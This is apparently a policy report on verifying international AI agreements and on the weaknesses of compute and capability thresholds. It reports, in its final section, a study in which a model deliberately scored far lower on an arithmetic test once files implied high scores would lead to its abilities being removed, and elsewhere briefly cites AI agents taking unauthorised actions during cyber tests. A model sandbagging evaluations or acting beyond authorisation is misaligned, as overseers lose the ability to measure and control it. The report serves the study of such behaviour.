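In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so a complete ban required on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. The two sides had other disagreements, but Daley picks out this one because science could not settle it. Each number reflected how much doubt a government would accept, and every extra inspection gave the other side another chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two countries signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have needed intrusive checks.

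Daley expects the same conflict over AI. To confirm that a run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the training work. That information could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do national security work. Even a series of totals might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store the figures and analyse them years later with better AI.

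A government that fears spying will hand over less information, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country can then cite that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach. Daley's main remedy is to design checks that show only whether a country is complying, and to let the inspected country see what inspectors collected and kept. He admits that nobody knows whether this can work against a hostile state.

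His argument applies much more strongly to undeclared runs than to declared ones. Checking that a declared commercial run matched its declaration need not reveal much. Ruling out undeclared runs may require inspecting military and intelligence sites, where governments have the most to hide. Two rivals could start by checking only declared commercial runs, much as the 1963 treaty left out underground tests, but each would then depend on its own intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones.

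Other researchers think the difficulties are manageable. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews three types of nuclear agreement and concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI development need be no harder than the verification achieved under those agreements. The preparation includes developing secure, affordable ways to check hardware and setting up an incomplete system that governments could extend quickly once they had the political will. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, suggests installing single-purpose monitoring hardware in data centres and building one shared data centre, verified by both sides, that could process confidential data without revealing it. Its outlook for detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons is pessimistic.

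A paper published on 24 November 2026 by Shih and colleagues, a group of twelve Chinese and Western experts, is the most direct test of whether the two sides can agree on any of this. It examines how to turn a general goal into a concrete claim that others can check. For example, "careful with powerful models" is too vague to check, but inspectors could check that a named data centre carried out no undeclared run above 10^26 operations between March and June. The paper discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspections would presumably belong to the first, cryptographic proofs to the second and monitoring hardware to the third.

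Shih and colleagues are cautious about how soon any of this could work, because the methods differ in maturity and finding arrangements that both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with authorities and companies. They want research on verification that both countries can trust. Daley likewise wants joint testing to begin before governments harden their positions. He cites the precedent of a group of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI would need much shorter cycles. The joint paper commits neither government, but it gives their officials a common list of options.

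### Testing the model

Chip and power records are enough to check a compute threshold, but to check a capability threshold, evaluators have to test the model itself. They need a version without the safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests, enough computing power to run long tasks and, ideally, access before training ends.

Neither leading country guarantees this access to outsiders. An American executive order provides for 30 days of voluntary oversight before deployment, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed going further by placing independent evaluators inside laboratories, with continuing access to training. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, compares this idea with China's rules. Chinese regulators can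 inspect the training data and algorithms of companies that offer AI services to the public, but no outside evaluator has a right to stay in a laboratory while it develops a model.

Testers are also short of money and authority. The main American testing body has a yearly budget of $15 million and its British counterpart almost $90 million, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. American developers released 59 notable models in a year, while British developers released one. Many of the best technical experts in China work at private institutes that cannot make a company show them its models, according to the article. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give the American body at least $84 million a year and let it station staff inside AI companies.

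Tests also need secure premises. Dong (2026) notes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that in August Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during controlled cyber tests, though they caused no known harm. The Institute for Progress suggests a highly secure data centre where evaluators could work with less risk of a model escaping. It cites a RAND estimate of $37 million to $50 million for a small trial version.

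Rival states will probably find it easier to agree on a compute threshold than a capability threshold, because testing a model requires much more access than counting chips, even though capability is a more direct measure of danger. They could then use compute to decide which models to test. A treaty would oblige each country to declare training runs above the threshold and have its own institute test the resulting models for an agreed list of capabilities. Other governments would need proof that the tests took place and that the results were genuine. Baker and colleagues include such proof in verification, but the methods for providing it are far less developed than those for counting chips.

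As with any compute filter, small but dangerous models would go untested. Baker and colleagues also warn that proving a run stayed below a given number of operations does not prove that the limit made anyone safer. Daley accepts compute as a warning sign for now but expects the parties will have to change what they monitor.

### Deciding that a model has crossed the threshold

Deciding whether a model has crossed a compute threshold is mostly arithmetic, and a technical secretariat could do it. Capability thresholds leave more room for argument. Evaluators might find that a model helps a beginner with four of the six steps in a dangerous procedure, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as material help. Under the companies' own safety policies, the developer decides. A national regulator could overrule the developer if the law allowed, but an international body could do so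 only if states had agreed to accept its rulings.

States may find it easier to let technical staff publish a finding by a fixed date and to choose the response themselves. The IAEA, ICAO and the FATF already separate findings from penalties. The staff's finding should distinguish crossing the threshold from breaching the agreement. In Daley's agreement, a country that declares a run above the threshold has complied, and the parties would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences are. Baker and colleagues add that inspectors could presume a breach when a country refuses to cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. Otherwise a government could prevent any finding by keeping inspectors out.

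A clear threshold also makes cooperation more likely. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough to prevent a climate catastrophe. When the players did not know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, contributions collapsed, even among people who wanted to cooperate, because each expected the others to hold back. A treaty's threshold differs because negotiators choose it, and choosing it does not show them where the real danger begins. But each government then knows when the others have promised to act, so a rough threshold that everyone accepts may be worth more than a better one still in dispute.

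### Four possible responses

The least demanding response is notification, where the developer's government tells other governments that the threshold has been crossed. A false alarm does little damage, so even a crude compute threshold can justify notification. Delay matters more than false alarms. The International Health Regulations give a state 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization once it has assessed an event as a possible international emergency. Nuclear authorities share a seven-level scale for incidents and accidents, so they don't have to argue about how to describe an event while it is happening.

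AI has no equivalent of either, and a government may have no information to pass on. Delo points out that no US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the White House accord sets no reporting deadline. According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the FRONTIER Act would require reports of critical incidents within 72 hours.

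Early notice gives other countries time to prepare. The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese models and models that anyone can download trail the frontier by about eight months. If a government learns on the first day that a new model can break into power companies' systems, it may have about eight months to secure those in its own country before similar models are widely available.

In a consultation, governments meet to compare test results and decide, for instance, who will warn hospitals and banks. The Norwegian and Finnish proposal would have states hold such meetings. Because governments can also use a meeting to put off a decision, the rules should set a date for the meeting and specify what happens if the participants cannot agree.

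Governments can also require added safeguards, such as stronger protection against theft or access limited to approved users. They already do this separately. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American authorities use export controls to decide which models the public may have, and that China is moving towards a similar system. But when countries act separately, a careful developer can lose customers to a less careful one abroad. Mengesha notes that Anthropic has reserved the option to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If countries required the same safeguards for each capability, developers would be under less pressure to lower theirs.

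A pause requires the most sacrifice and the most trust. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* reports that Vice President JD Vance, when asked whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, said he did not know, because China might carry on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose one of the strictest versions, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training, while people kept access to today's safe applications. The plan relies on verification, but the technical methods that would make verification less intrusive are not ready, according to Baker and colleagues. Notification and consultation could begin without those methods.

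### Agreeing on the response beforehand

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have policies that name capability levels and the precautions that follow. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on prevention inside one company and neglect what several organisations would do together if prevention failed, which he calls the coordination gap. The gap exists partly because a company that keeps staff and computing power ready for an emergency bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Companies also have reasons to stay vague, because a precise commitment limits what their managers can do later.

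Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a set of possible emergencies, and laboratories, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. For example, if a laboratory's plan for a stolen model relied on a cloud company closing certain accounts within an hour, but the cloud company planned to wait for a court order, the registry would reveal the conflict before a theft happened. Participants could also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own trigger was met, though someone would still have to decide whether it had been met.

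The Institute for Progress applies similar reasoning to the automation of AI research. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could fully automate their research by 2028, and the institute worries that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could prepare for. It wants the American testing body to develop guidelines now, with thresholds for unacceptable risk and required levels of human supervision. If a company passed a threshold, the government would consider encouraging it to move staff and computing power from automated research to safety work, society's defences or serving customers with existing models. The institute does not claim that current automation justifies this, and it does not ask anyone to commit to the guidelines yet.

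Like a conditional treaty, agreeing on thresholds early is attractive because sceptics can accept a promise they never expect to have to keep. This response is also milder than a pause, since the company can keep earning money from its models.

The proposal does not yet say what the thresholds would measure, and they will be difficult to word. Fist and colleagues describe a bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would require reports on internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research without being asked to. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it does not state how much acceleration counts. Checking a company's response would be harder than checking its compute total, because a company that moves its chips from research to serving customers may use as much compute as before. Inspectors would have to know what kind of work the chips were doing. Meters that infer this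 from power use might help, but the institute considers them immature.

The institute wants Washington to use its new dialogue with Beijing to develop guidelines and prepare verification measures together. It also recommends tighter controls on chip exports and more spying on Chinese laboratories, partly because a longer American lead would leave more time to manage the risks. These aims may conflict. By Daley's reasoning, a country with a large and lasting lead gains little from mutual warning, and China would have more reason to suspect inspectors if American intelligence agencies were already targeting its laboratories.

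## How compute thresholds lose their meaning

Even an exact measurement of a developer's compute is little help to inspectors once the threshold is out of date. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold covers too many models. Gains in algorithmic efficiency have the opposite effect, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute and stay below the threshold. Covering too many models matters most if the threshold was meant to single out the frontier, while missing some matters most if it was meant to catch a dangerous capability.

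### The arithmetic from 10^25

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 4 to 6. Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, the size of the world's largest training run at the time. After three years of 5-fold annual growth, the largest run would use 125 times as much compute as the threshold.

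Suppose the legislature set the threshold at 10^25 operations because the first model that could help a beginner plan a cyberattack was trained with that much compute. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3-fold a year, after three years the same ability takes 1/27 as much compute (3 × 3 × 3 = 27), or about 3.7 × 10^23 operations.

| Years after the law | Largest training run | Compute for an ability that first took 10^25 |
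|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

By the third year, a legislature should have raised its threshold to about 10^27 if it wants to single out the frontier, or lowered it to 3.7 × 10^23 if it wants to catch models with the original ability. The first figure is thousands of times the second, so no revision can serve both purposes, and a legislature that never wrote down its purpose cannot tell whether to raise or lower its threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, recommends stating the desired outcome first and then designing the threshold around it. It also recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric itself as well as update the number.

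Known training runs roughly fit the 5-fold trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, which implies growth of about 4-fold a year. Epoch still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, although 5-fold annual growth would have led to a run of about 5 × 10^27 by December 2026. Growth may have slowed, or larger runs may be undisclosed, since companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch considers its most confident estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 and its speculative ones to within a factor of 30. A regulator who relied on public information might not know how far the frontier had moved.

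Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the number of operations a dollar buys on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 operations that cost about $7 million in 2024 would cost about $2.6 million in 2027. Cheaper chips let smaller developers cross the threshold without making a model trained with 10^25 operations any more dangerous. Combined with 3-fold annual gains in efficiency, they would also cut the cost of matching the 2024 model's abilities to about $100,000. A law could then burden small companies with harmless models while missing others whose models have the abilities it was meant to cover.

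Heim and Koessler add that the rate of efficiency gains sets only an upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall. If hospitals and power companies improve their defences as quickly as models improve at hacking, an ability that was alarming in 2024 may no longer need special oversight. Under the AI Act, the European Commission must take algorithmic and hardware improvements into account when it updates the threshold, but the Act does not mention changes in society's defences.

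### How fast efficiency improves

Published estimates of the yearly gain range from about 3-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

The 3-fold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. They collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on how well models predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given accuracy halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The data fitted a wide range of halving times, from 5 months (5.3-fold a year) to 14 months (1.8-fold a year). The estimate covers only text prediction, so it leaves out most of what developers do afterwards to make a model useful.

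*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025), a later paper, gives an estimate of about 6-fold. It puts scores from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) on one scale and compares how much compute earlier and later models needed to reach the same level. Benchmark scores reflect training in following instructions and reasoning through problems, so this method picks up improvements that measures of text prediction miss.

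The highest range, 16-fold to 60-fold, comes from Aaron Scher's late 2025 analysis of catch-up progress, his term for how quickly the minimum compute needed for a given capability falls once some developer has reached it. Unlike the first developer, those that follow can copy published methods, train on text generated by a leading model, and concentrate on the skills that benchmarks test.

DeepSeek's V3, for example, was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. V3 still scored slightly higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (88.5 per cent against 86.4). This implies that the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of just under three each year. V3 was also much better at mathematics and programming, so a comparison based on those skills would show a faster fall.

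The choice of estimate changes the result as much as a thousandfold after three years. If the compute required falls 6-fold a year, an ability that first took 10^25 operations would take 4.6 × 10^22. At 16-fold, it would take 2.4 × 10^21. At 60-fold, it would take 4.6 × 10^19, which one A100 chip at full speed could perform in less than two days. The last result is hard to believe, which suggests that the highest rates describe a short period of rapid copying and cannot continue for years.

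Efficiency gains also depend on model size. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained small models with and without the main inventions of the preceding decade. Those inventions explained only a small part of the improvement that Ho's team estimated for 2012 to 2023. Most of the rest came from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Efficiency may therefore have improved much faster at the frontier than in small models, and a rate measured at one scale does not reliably predict the rate at the other.

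The catch-up rate is in principle the most relevant rate for a threshold meant to catch a dangerous capability, because the model that reaches that capability with the least compute is the one the largest number of people could build. The catch-up rate is also the least certain. A drafter could reasonably treat 3-fold a year as a slow case and test whether the regime would still work at 10-fold or more.

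### Capability that the training total misses

Efficiency estimates combine many improvements, some of which add almost nothing to training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of technical ways to enforce AI rules, lists several improvements that weaken compute thresholds, including distillation, fine-tuning and using more compute when a model answers.

#### Compute spent on answering

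A developer can improve a model's answer by letting the model write out its reasoning first. At two operations per parameter for each token, a 500-token answer from a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 7 × 10^13 operations. If the model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning and answer, it uses a hundred times as many, or 7 × 10^15. That is only about a billionth of the 6.3 × 10^24 operations used to train the model, and none of it counts towards the training total.

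Another method is to let the model try many times and keep the best result. If a model solves a problem in 5 per cent of its attempts, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 92 per cent. The method works only if someone can recognise a success. That is easy when the task is breaking into a computer, because the attacker either gets in or does not, but harder when the task is designing a new molecule.

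Using more compute to answer questions can improve a model's performance considerably. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and 87.5 per cent when it used 172 times as much compute to answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that changes made after pre-training (the main training run, in which a model learns to predict text) can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. A model trained with 10^24 operations could then perform like one trained with between 5 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^25, a range that includes the EU's threshold.

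Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI and compute, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that using more compute at answer time "threatens to break" the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He also says that extra answer-time compute stops helping at some point, and that getting past that point takes substantial research. Somebody who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Renting more chips is therefore not enough to turn a weak model into a frontier model.

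Existing threshold regimes attach no duty to the compute that models use to answer, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of possible rules on such compute. Adding it to the training total would be difficult. The amount depends on what each user asks, so nobody knows it before release, and the total for all users would mostly measure the model's popularity. A rule could instead require developers to test a model with as much answer-time compute as a well-funded user could afford. That amount would have to rise over time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

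#### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Models reason at length largely because developers train them to. After pre-training, the developer gives the model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts at each problem, and training reinforces the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. The model can then benefit from extra answer-time compute that would have been wasted before.

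In January 2025 DeepSeek described how it applied this method to V3. The model's score on problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 per cent to over 70 per cent. The company later reported that the training took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4 per cent of the 2.79 million used for V3. The resulting model is far better at mathematics than V3, but its total training compute is almost the same.

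Reinforcement learning can also use so much compute that counting only pre-training badly understates the total. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only pre-training, partly because later training usually added about 1 per cent. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest addition they knew of was 14 per cent. In July 2025 xAI said it had run reinforcement learning for Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". If the two stages used equal amounts of compute, a regulator who followed the 2024 advice would record only half the total. The EU and the American states were right to include later training in their counts.

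Some drafters would give post-training a separate threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, reports that Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10^23 operations as well as training above 10^24. A lower threshold for post-training makes sense because a relatively small amount of reinforcement learning can change a model so much. At DeepSeek's scale, however, this limit would probably have had little effect. Four per cent of V3's 3.3 × 10^24 operations is about 1.3 × 10^23, only just above the proposed limit, and the actual count was probably lower because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently than pre-training.

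#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The teacher solves many problems and writes out its reasoning, the developer discards the wrong answers, and the student learns to imitate the rest. The student avoids most of the trial and error the teacher went through.

DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to distil the reasoning model it had built from V3 into several smaller models. One had only about 7 billion parameters, and by the usual rule of thumb its entire training took less than 10^24 operations. It solved 55.5 per cent of the competition problems. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which Epoch estimates took 3.8 × 10^25 operations, solved 9.3 per cent. GPT-4o was still the better model overall, with far broader knowledge and the ability to handle many more kinds of task. But a regulator worried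 about one specific skill would have found that the model better at it was well below the EU's threshold, while GPT-4o was above it.

DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, without a teacher. That model solved 47 per cent of the problems, while a distilled model of the same size solved 72.6 per cent. Small models seem to acquire such abilities more easily after someone has trained a large one. Oversight of the largest runs can therefore give warning of what smaller models will soon be able to do. But the smaller models can still go unnoticed, particularly since the Commission's counting rules leave out the compute used to train a teacher.

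#### Modifying an existing model

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can continue its training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in pre-training. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, adding 1 per cent brings the total to 9.09 × 10^24, still below the threshold, even if the extra training gives the model detailed knowledge of dangerous chemistry.

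*Beyond Training* cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify two further routes. A developer can reuse parts of existing models in a new one, or add parameters to a trained model and train it further. In both cases the new developer does only part of the training behind the final model. A law that counts cumulative compute should include the earlier training too, but the new developer may not know how much compute the original developer used.

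The Commission's guidelines normally treat someone who modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This means the many thousands of people who make harmless adjustments don't have to evaluate their models. But the rule will also miss nearly all dangerous fine-tuning. A regime would have to address that through the original developer's decision to publish the model or through laws against misuse.

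### How many models will pass the threshold

Some capable models fall below the threshold, and the number of models above it keeps rising. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that number by projecting the total compute developers will use for training each year and dividing it among models of different sizes according to past patterns.

| Threshold | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 per cent interval |
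|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 165 models | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 | 81 models | 45 to 148 |

The number of new models above a fixed compute threshold grows each year. When the threshold is at the frontier, only one or two companies can reach it. As the frontier advances, their main competitors train models above it, followed by smaller companies, and the leaders' cheaper models exceed it too. A threshold defined relative to the largest training run would cover a much steadier number of new models each year.

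The most recent full count is too old to show whether the forecast is on track. By mid-2025 Epoch had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that had probably passed 10^25, and could not rule out another 22. Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent interval for the end of 2026 is 51 to 119 models. The 33 models appeared over about 27 months, starting with GPT-4. At that average pace there would be about 55 by the end of 2026, near the bottom of the interval. The count would reach the middle only if the pace increased, as Kumar and Manning assume it will.

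Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It combined six inputs, including investment in the largest training run, the price of computing and the number of new models a year. Its projections for 2027 ranged from about 10 models in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and only one or two companies keep up, to about 80 in an aggressive one. If Mondaq's July 2026 description of "a handful" is accurate, the conservative scenario looks closest so far, though undisclosed models could change that.

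Epoch's figures also depend on what counts as a model. Epoch treats V3 and the reasoning model built from it as one, because they share a pre-training run, and it includes only models notable by criteria such as citations or wide use. Of at least 324 models above 10^23, only 156 qualified. A regulator that counted every substantially retrained version separately could face far more cases than either forecast implies. But both forecasts are cumulative, and withdrawn models need little further attention, so the number of new models each year is a better guide to how many evaluators a regulator should hire.

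### Are compute thresholds still worth using?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the fullest case against compute thresholds before most of this evidence existed. Her paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) called them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". It argues that the relationship between compute and capability changes too quickly for any fixed threshold to work. On one public leaderboard, the top score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 easily beat Falcon, which had 180 billion.

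Some of these examples compare models by size, which is different from training compute. The comparison with Falcon also holds for compute, since the small Llama used about 7.2 × 10^23 operations and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24. Hooker also says a much smaller model beat BLOOM, which had 176 billion parameters. But BLOOM trained on only about 366 billion tokens, which took roughly 3.9 × 10^23 operations, about half as many as the small Llama used. A small model that beats BLOOM may therefore have used more training compute.

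Hooker's objection to the choice of number is harder to answer. No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26, and researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. The US executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological data. One existing model had used six times that much compute without any clear sign of greater danger. A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data to less than half of the training data.

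A compute threshold can also miss a biology model that warrants strict oversight. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should place ESM3, a protein-design model, in the AI Act's strictest category, although training it took only 10^24 operations. The Commission can do so, but somebody first has to notice the model and make the case, whereas the Act automatically covers models above its threshold.

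Hooker also objected that laws did not specify how to count operations. The Commission's guidelines now specify much of this, but they still count one model at a time. Several modest models working together can do things that none of them could do alone, and good tools can let a single model do things it otherwise couldn't.

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds, which they would use only as a first filter. With the methods available at any one time, a developer who uses less compute to evade the filter generally gets a weaker model. They expected efficiency to improve gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They also expected post-training improvements to help large models at least as much as small ones, so a small model would be unlikely to overtake one trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

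Evidence since 2024 supports part of that reply. Epoch can often estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, which would be impossible if compute and capability were no longer related. However, the method works only among models of similar efficiency, and Epoch does not use it for reasoning models because the compute they use to answer questions distorts the comparison. Lawmakers also still find compute useful. New York and Illinois adopted thresholds of 10^26 after Hooker's criticism, and the California report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

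DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student model beat a model trained with about 40 times as much compute at competition mathematics, which counts against the expectation that small models would not overtake much larger ones. That is one skill, and newer large models have since done far better, but a dangerous capability may also be one skill. Heim and Koessler suggested setting the threshold about ten times lower to allow for future post-training improvements. That margin would last about two years if efficiency improves 3-fold a year, and ten months if it improves 16-fold a year.

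If regulators use compute only as a filter, they can easily exempt low-risk models that it catches, but this does not help with dangerous models that it misses. Heim and Koessler would leave some of these missed models to other laws. That may work for a specialised biological tool with a known use, but a small general model that acquires the same ability is harder to find.

Compute thresholds remain a sound way to decide which new frontier models to examine first, provided regulators raise them as frontier training compute grows. But they are a poor way to control a known dangerous capability for more than a year or two. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best openly published models were six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. A regulator that saw a dangerous capability in a closed model could use that time to prepare defences, but could not assume that the open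 models that later matched it would cross the same compute threshold.

The reply is less useful for treaties that use compute as a limit. Of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, four would ban training above a set number of operations: 10^24 in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in two. If efficiency triples each year, then two years after a treaty is signed, a developer can use 10^27 operations to build a model that would have taken 9 × 10^27 at signing. The parties would be complying with the treaty while allowing models they had meant to prohibit.

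## How capability thresholds lose their meaning

If training compute is a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, drafters could base the threshold on the capability itself, so that it applies however little compute a developer used. But someone has to design a test for that capability, and in 2026 several well-known tests stopped giving useful results for the strongest models. Thresholds that compare a model with existing tools also shift as those tools improve. And AI companies set many of today's capability thresholds themselves and can rewrite them.

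### Tests that models outgrow

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). It then solved the last problem that no AI model had solved, and Epoch declared the test saturated. A saturated test can't distinguish between strong models because they all score close to the maximum.

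Corrections to the benchmark may explain part of the rise. In June 2026 Epoch published a revised set of 43 problems, in an update that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the answer key lower scores because correct solutions are marked wrong. But they cannot explain most of the change. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5 per cent would have meant solving about 9 per cent of the valid ones.

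A threshold of 50 per cent on this test would have worked only for the first models to pass it. After that, a regulator who wanted a higher threshold would have needed a harder test.

Saturation is a bigger problem when a test can only rule danger out. In biology, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing does not show that the risk is high, since answering questions about a pathogen is different from growing one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

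METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, has reached a similar limit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In 2026, METR put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

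Suppose a treaty had set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week. If horizons double every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June 2026, a horizon of 16 hours in March would have passed 40 in August, and METR could not have confirmed it with its tasks. Longer tasks would help, but people must first do them to establish how long they take. One attempt at each of a hundred 40-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work, about two years for one person.

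### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems taken from real software projects. OpenAI had software developers screen out bad problems before it published the set in 2024. In February 2026 it audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 per cent of the set, so a model that solved everything correctly could have scored as little as 84 per cent. A threshold of 90 per cent might therefore have been impossible to reach honestly.

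The audit also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems during training, which raises scores. The two faults shift scores in opposite directions and affect each model differently, so a regulator could not fix the threshold by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI withdrew its support for the test, and later for another, SWE-bench Pro.

Leaked answers can also cast doubt on a test of a dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of those flaws in training, so the company built a new set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs website code. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test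 it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Using new problems is the right remedy for leaks, but it makes a threshold harder to keep constant, because a score of 50 per cent may take more skill on one set than on the next. Small sets also give imprecise scores. A model that can solve half of all such problems will often score anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent on a set of 20.

### Two scores on the same day

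On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools and memory, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. If a regime had set a threshold of 80 per cent, the choice of harness would have determined whether Astra crossed it.

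The foundation treats the standard harness as the fair basis for comparing companies. A regulator worried about misuse has more reason to use the higher score, since an attacker will choose whatever works best. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, takes this approach. Its testers use the model's strongest settings, the best supporting software available and a version that rarely refuses.

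Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A regime that tests only before release would miss a model that crossed the threshold a year later.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also perform differently because it is being tested. In December 2024 the British group Apollo Research gave several models an arithmetic test and let them read files about the consequences of their scores. Some files said that the developer would remove a model's arithmetic ability if it solved more than half the problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 99 per cent of the problems when the files gave it a reason to do well and 34 per cent when they gave it a reason to do badly (Meinke and colleagues, *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*).

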